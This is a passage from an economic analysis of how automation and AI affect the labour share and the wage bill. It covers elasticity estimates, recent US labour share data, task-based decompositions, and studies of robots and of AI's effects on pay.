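For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the gain in output is 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and infinite under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). The formula understates the gain because it leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. In an economy where people initially did all the work, moving them to the remaining tasks would raise the gain at σ = 0.3 from 19 to 78 per cent.

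If people permanently keep 5 per cent of tasks while machines become ever more productive at the rest, the labour share is 5 per cent under Cobb-Douglas, but it approaches 100 per cent if σ is below 1, because only human work remains scarce. If machines can also do the last 5 per cent, people and machines become interchangeable in every task. The elasticity between tasks then no longer affects the wage, and the labour share tends to zero as the number of machines grows.

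This change is more abrupt when there is more capital. With 1,000 units of capital per worker and σ = 0.5, the wage rises to 266 when machines do 97 per cent of tasks, then falls to 1 as they take over almost all the rest. Under Cobb-Douglas, it peaks at 83, when machines do 82 per cent of tasks. A high and rising wage is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe from further automation.

The collapse comes before machines can do everything, as in the simulations by Korinek and Suh. In the example with 1,000 units, people would still have 0.1 per cent of tasks when the wage reaches 1.

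It is much harder to model how soon the last tasks will be automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation follows the historical pattern of US business, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in their model around 2060. Both simulations use rates of automation measured before 2024, so they do not capture any later acceleration.

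### Estimates of the elasticity

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2021), the largest survey of the evidence, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collect 3,186 estimates of the capital-labour elasticity from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally. They argue that publication bias accounts for much of this closeness to 1, which would otherwise seem to justify Cobb-Douglas.

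A negative elasticity makes little theoretical sense, so researchers who get one from noisy data tend to discard it and try another specification. Noise can just as easily produce estimates that are much too high, but no obvious cut-off marks those as mistakes, so researchers publish them. If this happens, imprecise studies should report higher elasticities than precise ones, and Gechert and colleagues find that they do. Extrapolating to a study with no statistical error gives an average of about 0.5. Several other correction methods give between 0.43 and 0.55.

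Their preferred figure is lower still, at 0.3, with 0.6 as the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. It depends on the judgements that comparing industries is better than comparing countries, and that a study should use information on firms' demand for capital as well as labour. Estimates based on capital demand average 0.4, about half the average for those based on labour demand.

The first of these judgements is debatable here. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a study of situations in which firms cannot reassign tasks recovers the elasticity between tasks. Differences between countries have often lasted for decades, long enough for firms to automate in response to high wages, but year-to-year changes within an industry are too brief for that. Part of the gap between high and low estimates may therefore reflect how much time firms had to automate, and not just errors in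 the high estimates.

Newer estimates are also below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young. Autor and Kausik's 0.92 for the United States is higher, but it comes from an approximation that depends on the units of measurement. All of these figures are for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is at least as high as σ, the elasticity between tasks, so they are upper limits for σ. A σ of 0.5 or less is more plausible than 1.

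### How far Cobb-Douglas can be trusted

Cobb-Douglas approximates the long-run effect of automation on the wage bill fairly well if capital is easy to expand. In the years before capital catches up, it understates the loss by half or more. It also understates the labour share over decades of capital accumulation. With a capital-labour elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 60 per cent, 10 per cent more capital per worker raises the share by about 2.4 percentage points, whereas under Cobb-Douglas the share does not change.

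*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* checks its results under both forms. The model has a market sector and a more labour-intensive public sector. In its main scenario, another 5 per cent of tasks are automated in the market sector and another 2.5 per cent in the public sector. Under Cobb-Douglas, the European Union's budget deficit rises by 0.87 per cent of value added if public services keep up with demand, mostly because income shifts from labour to more lightly taxed capital.

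With complementary tasks, that shift is no longer certain. Automation raises the wage, and a higher wage raises labour's share of spending in public services, which could outweigh the displacement. The paper proves that it does not, for any σ below 1, at the values for the EU and each member state. The result is robust partly because the assumed cost saving is only 20 per cent. When labour costs little more than capital, the labour share stays close to 1−I whatever the elasticity. In the market sector, it would be 49 per cent at σ = 0.5, compared with 46 per cent under Cobb-Douglas.

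The CES check covers only the direction of the effect, and only with a fixed rental price, where the elasticity matters least. In a separate calculation under Cobb-Douglas, the paper holds the capital stock fixed, and the wage falls by 9 to 10 per cent instead of rising by 2.8 per cent. At σ = 0.5, each small step of automation would lower the wage by about twice as much as under Cobb-Douglas. The 20 per cent saving would also disappear once machines had taken over roughly 3 per cent of tasks, so firms would stop automating before completing the scenario.

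## What the data show about labour shares and wage bills

The US labour share is at its lowest since records began in 1947, but the total wage bill is still growing faster than prices, because output has risen by more than labour's share has fallen. Automation's contribution to the fall is less clear, because market power, trade and changes in measurement can also lower the share, and official statistics do not record how many tasks machines do.

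### The latest US figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in the nonfarm business sector at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The series peaked at 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4 per cent for the 1980s, 61.7 per cent for the 1990s and 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020.

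EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, in a November speech, put the labour share at 52.8 per cent for the second quarter. That figure predates a revision of the national accounts. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of output, and the Bureau's revised indexes for these two imply a share of about 53.4 per cent in the second quarter. The share therefore fell again in the third quarter, although a comparison with the unrevised figure suggests a small recovery. The 0.6-point revision is two-thirds as large as the fall over the whole year, which is a reason not to read much into one quarter.

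The next table shows whether the wage bill itself fell in the revised data. The real wage bill is hours worked multiplied by real hourly pay (wages and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices).

| Nonfarm business, 2017 = 100 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 126.2 | 126.6 | 127.2 | 128.0 | 129.1 |
| Hours worked | 105.7 | 105.6 | 105.8 | 105.9 | 105.9 |
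| Real hourly pay | 109.7 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.5 | 110.8 |
| Real wage bill | 116.0 | 116.8 | 117.5 | 117.0 | 117.3 |
| Labour share | 53.9% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.4% | 53.0% |

Over the year the real wage bill rose by 1.2 per cent and output by 2.3 per cent. Nearly all of the increase in the wage bill came from higher hourly pay, since hours grew by only 0.2 per cent.

The identity B = sY gives a smaller increase. The labour share fell by 1.6 per cent of its level, and subtracting that from output growth leaves a rise of about 0.6 per cent. The identity uses the price of business output, which rose by 4.1 per cent, instead of consumer prices, which rose by about 3.5 per cent.

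In the second quarter of 2026 the real wage bill fell by about 0.4 per cent while output grew by 0.6 per cent. Inflation is a simpler explanation for this combination than automation, although models of automation can also produce it. Business output prices rose at an annual rate of 7 per cent that quarter, while hourly pay rose at only 4 per cent. The same quarter accounts for more than half of the year's fall in the labour share.

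Since 2017 the real wage bill has grown by 17 per cent and output by 29 per cent. If the labour share had stayed at its 2017 level of about 56.5 per cent, the wage bill would now be nearly 7 per cent higher, assuming the same output.

### Why the measures differ

The lower figure of 49.6 per cent for the third quarter comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts. It leaves out the pay of the self-employed and divides by gross domestic income, which includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. That rent involves almost no labour. Gross domestic income also includes government and nonprofit organisations, where pay makes up most of measured output. The nonfarm business sector excludes all three and covers about 76 per cent of GDP.

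Both measures are also gross, so they count depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out capital, as part of income. Suppose output is 100, pay is 53 and depreciation is 15. Labour then receives 53 per cent of gross income and 62 per cent of net income, which excludes depreciation. If depreciation rises to 18 and pay falls to 51, the gross share drops by two points but the net share stays at about 62 per cent, so owners gain almost nothing relative to workers. Spending on computers and software, which lose value quickly, can shift the figures this way.

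The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) lists depreciation and the income of the self-employed among the main difficulties in measuring the labour share, but finds that the decline since the pandemic appears under different measures and definitions. Barr attributes part of the longer fall to changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital, but says that a downward trend remains after adjustments.

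### Splitting the growth of the US wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* splits the growth of the US wage bill per person into five parts to estimate what automation contributed over a longer period.

The productivity effect is the growth of output per person. If the labour share never changed, the wage bill would grow at this rate. The other four parts account for changes in the share. The composition effect arises when output shifts between industries with different labour shares. The substitution effect arises within an industry when wages change relative to the cost of capital, with the allocation of tasks unchanged. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the rest to changes in which tasks people do. They count a fall in this remainder as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, the gain from new tasks.

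The substitution effect in an industry is

(1−σ)(1−s) × (growth of w/R − growth of labour's productivity relative to capital's)

The substitution effect is zero under Cobb-Douglas, where σ = 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo set σ at 0.8 and assume that labour's relative productivity grew by 2 per cent a year before 1987 and 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. If wages rise by 3.5 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital, and the labour share is 60 per cent, the post-1987 rate gives a substitution effect of 0.2 × 0.4 × (3.5 − 1.5), or 0.16 per cent a year.

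The estimates of displacement (automating tasks) and reinstatement (creating new tasks for workers) assume that an industry does only one of the two in any five-year period. If an industry does both, the data show only the net effect, so both estimates are probably too low.

| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
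| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Composition and substitution (remainder) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Growth of the wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly replaced the ones that machines took over, and the wage bill grew in line with output. In the second, displacement was twice as large as reinstatement, and the net loss of tasks lowered the wage bill by about 10 per cent over thirty years. Slower productivity growth reduced wage bill growth more, by 0.86 percentage points a year, compared with 0.34 points from the worsening balance of tasks.

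At σ = 0.5, which is closer to most estimates of the elasticity of substitution, the substitution effect would be two and a half times as large. If wages were rising faster than labour's relative productivity, this effect pushed the labour share up, so the loss of tasks must have been larger than the table shows.

A larger problem is that the productivity effect includes growth from every source, so the decomposition does not give the total effect of automation on the wage bill. A rough Cobb-Douglas calculation shows that the same displacement estimate is consistent with either a fall or a rise in the wage bill. At a labour share of 60 per cent, displacement of 0.70 per cent a year means machines took over 0.42 per cent of all tasks each year. Suppose they saved 30 per cent of the cost of labour on those tasks. With a fixed capital stock, automation would have lowered the wage bill by 0.55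 per cent a year, or 15 per cent over the three decades. With capital available at a fixed rental price, it would have raised the wage bill by 0.25 per cent a year, or 8 per cent in total. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because three decades is long enough for much of the capital to accumulate, but it leaves out lost pay premiums.

### Germany, France, Italy and Spain

De Nardis and Parente (2021), in *Technology, Task and wage-bill changes in the EU countries*, apply the same method to Germany, France, Italy and Spain from 1970 to 2017. They drop the assumption that product markets are competitive, which lets them separate changes in markups (the excess of prices over costs) from changes in tasks.

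Wage bill growth slowed in most of these countries over the last three decades of the period, again mainly because productivity growth weakened. The wage bill also grew more slowly than productivity, because displacement accelerated and new tasks did not make up for it.

Displacement was smaller in the European countries than in the United States. In the most recent period, reinstatement sped up somewhat in the European countries but slowed down in the United States. American displacement accelerated most in manufacturing, while low-technology services played a large part in displacement in most of the European countries. In Italy and Spain, these services also created new tasks for people.

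Since the task effect is a remainder, it could contain almost anything that lowers the labour share. De Nardis and Parente therefore compare their displacement estimates with direct signs of automation, and find that the estimates correlate with the number of jobs exposed to automation and with investment in software. This supports their interpretation but doesn't show how much of the remainder is due to automation.

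As De Nardis and Parente acknowledge, the method also uses the wage bill to represent demand for labour without separating changes in the price of labour from changes in its quantity. It therefore cannot show whether displacement lowered wage rates, as in the task model, or the amount of paid work, as in Bayraktar's model.

### What industrial robots did to pay and employment

Robots are easier to study because firms can count them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand US workers lowers wages by 0.42 per cent and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points. If about 60 per cent of adults have jobs, employment falls by about 0.33 per cent. Together, the falls in wages and employment reduce the wage bill by roughly 0.75 per cent.

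Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Each area's exposure depends on which industries employed its people before robots arrived and how many robots those industries later added. An area with many car workers, for example, is much more exposed than one with many hotel workers. US industries might have bought robots because of another change that also affected employment, such as a surge in local wages. To reduce this risk, they predict US adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

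One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's wages by 0.77 per cent and its employment rate by 0.39 percentage points relative to less exposed areas. The national estimates are smaller because robots make goods cheaper for buyers elsewhere, which raises demand for labour there. Comparing areas leaves out this shared gain, so Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate it with a model of trade between areas. The local estimates are therefore closer to direct evidence than the national ones.

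The model assumes that robots save about 30 per cent of the cost of labour. Under Cobb-Douglas production with a labour share of 60 per cent, automation raises the wage bill only if the saving exceeds 81 per cent when the capital stock is fixed, or 57 per cent when the elasticity of capital supply is 1. For a saving of 30 per cent to raise the wage bill, that elasticity must be above about 3.7, or above 4.3 at today's labour share of 53 per cent. An estimated loss from robots is therefore what the theory would predict for a period in which capital had only partly adjusted. The estimate does not independently test the theory, because the national effect is calculated using the same assumed saving.

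The results from Europe are mixed, as the survey by De Nardis and Parente shows:

| Study | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chiacchio and colleagues | Six EU countries | Lower employment, little effect on wages |
| Klenert and colleagues | 28 EU countries | Employment 0.2 per cent higher for each extra robot per thousand workers |
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany | No effect on total employment |
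| Dottori | Italy | No effect on total employment, slightly higher wages for workers in manufacturing |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | France | Lower employment and a lower labour share |
| Koch and colleagues | Spain | More jobs at firms with robots, fewer at firms without, and a lower labour share |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. According to Klenert and colleagues, data on individual firms and workers tend to show positive or insignificant effects, while data on whole industries or countries are more often negative. Competition between firms may explain the difference. In the Spanish study, firms that adopted robots increased their net employment by 10 per cent over four years and their productivity by up to 25 per cent, but firms that did not lost many jobs. If the adopters took business from the others, their gains would overstate the effect on the whole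 economy. Firms that buy robots may also have been growing already.

An area or country that exports robot-made goods may also keep more of its workers than one that sells mostly at home, because it can take sales from foreign competitors. About 99 per cent of robots in the EU are in manufacturing, so we can learn little from these studies about automation in offices or shops.

### Other explanations for the falling share

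Market power can produce the same fall in the labour share without any automation. If firms charge μ times their costs, labour's share in the task model is no longer 1−I but

s = (1−I)/μ

Raising the markup μ from 1.10 to 1.22 lowers the labour share by 10 per cent of its level, about as much as Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to the net loss of tasks between 1987 and 2017. Their method assumes competition, so it would count such a rise in markups as displacement. The rise would be worse for pay than automation that lowered the share by the same amount, because higher markups bring no offsetting cost saving.

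The Boston Fed compares industries to test the two explanations for the fall since the pandemic. It finds that technology played some role and evidence for a separate rise in market power is more limited. Technology may also have created market power, for example if a firm's software lowers its costs and competitors cannot copy it. In that case the two explanations overlap, and attributing the fall to one or the other would be misleading.

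Globalisation can lower the domestic labour share when firms move labour-intensive work abroad. Suppose an industry produces 100 of value and pays workers 62, then moves overseas assembly work that accounted for 10 of value, all of it pay. Domestic workers now receive 52 out of 90, or 58 per cent, although no machine has replaced anyone. A GDN Online news report partly attributes the decline over several decades to the shift of relatively well-paid manufacturing jobs overseas and to weaker unions. Offshoring fits the fall in the early 2000s better than the recent one, because the Boston Fed finds the recent fall in many industries, presumably including some that face little foreign competition.

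The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* instead blames policy decisions that weakened workers' bargaining position, and argues that technology has had little to do with slow wage growth. A loss of bargaining power would remove pay premiums and so lower the labour share. But Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* points out that the share used to rise when unemployment was low, because workers could demand more, and that it has lately fallen despite low unemployment. Bargaining power may have declined for lasting reasons, or something else may be lowering the share.

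*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, divides the change in the payroll share (wages and salaries without benefits) into changes within fourteen broad sectors and shifts of output between them. Nearly all of the fall between 2019 and 2024 happened within sectors, as it did in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012, so a move away from labour-intensive sectors explains little of it. Automation, markups, weaker bargaining power and a shift of output to large firms with low labour shares could each cause a fall within sectors.

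### Whether AI has lowered the share

Most of the fall in the US labour share came too early for modern AI to have caused it. The share dropped sharply between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also dates the recent productivity gains to before AI.

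The productivity figures support this view, at least so far. US output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. If AI had automated many tasks at a large cost saving, productivity should have grown unusually fast. So-so automation, which adds little to output, would not have this effect.

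AI is a more plausible explanation for the most recent data. Barr describes the decline as particularly steep over the past year, which the New York Fed's breakdown by sector does not cover. Inflation accounts for much of the drop in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, however, prices rose more slowly, and productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent while hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, grew at only about 0.9 per cent. Automation could cause that gap, but so could an ordinary cyclical rise in productivity that pay has yet to catch up with.

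AI can also affect pay before it automates any jobs. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that investment in data centres is crowding out investment in housing, factories and other capital that employs far more people. Under Cobb-Douglas, wages fall when workers have less capital to work with. Krugman expects slower wage growth and thinks real wages could conceivably fall. The argument depends on savings being scarce, because if the supply of capital were unlimited, data centres would not have to displace other investment.

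### Studies of AI and pay

Early studies that follow individual workers find little effect of AI on pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and for workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on either in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, so there was little gain for workers and employers to share.

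Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find a larger effect on employment. They use records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers in occupations with different exposure to AI, controlling for changes that affect a whole firm. In the first version of the paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall for older workers in the same occupations, and there was little difference in pay.

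That combination resembles what happens when wages are rigid and workers lose paid work instead, so a study of wages alone could miss most of the effect on the group's wage bill. The relative fall of 13 per cent does not imply that total employment fell, since some of the young people may have found work in other occupations. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also affected technology firms in these years, although the controls for firms should remove much of this effect.

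Both studies use data from no later than 2025, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. In November 2026, Barr still judged that AI had displaced relatively few workers and had added some jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

### Bayraktar's test of the current economy

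Bayraktar tries to place the current US economy between his adverse and productivity-led scenarios. He combines data on AI adoption, investment, share ownership and how much of any extra income households spend with values for the effect of AI on pay. The result is −0.0036, close to the boundary at zero, and the uncertainty bands extend to both sides of it, so the estimate does not establish which side of the boundary the economy is on.

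The bands are also too narrow, because the values for AI's effect on pay are only illustrative. The result is so close to zero that slightly different values would reverse its sign.

The current labour share does not help to choose between the scenarios, because it is lower in the one where total pay rises. The US wage bill grew by 1.2 per cent in a year, but that growth could have many causes other than automation, and the scenarios compare economies that have fully adjusted to automation.
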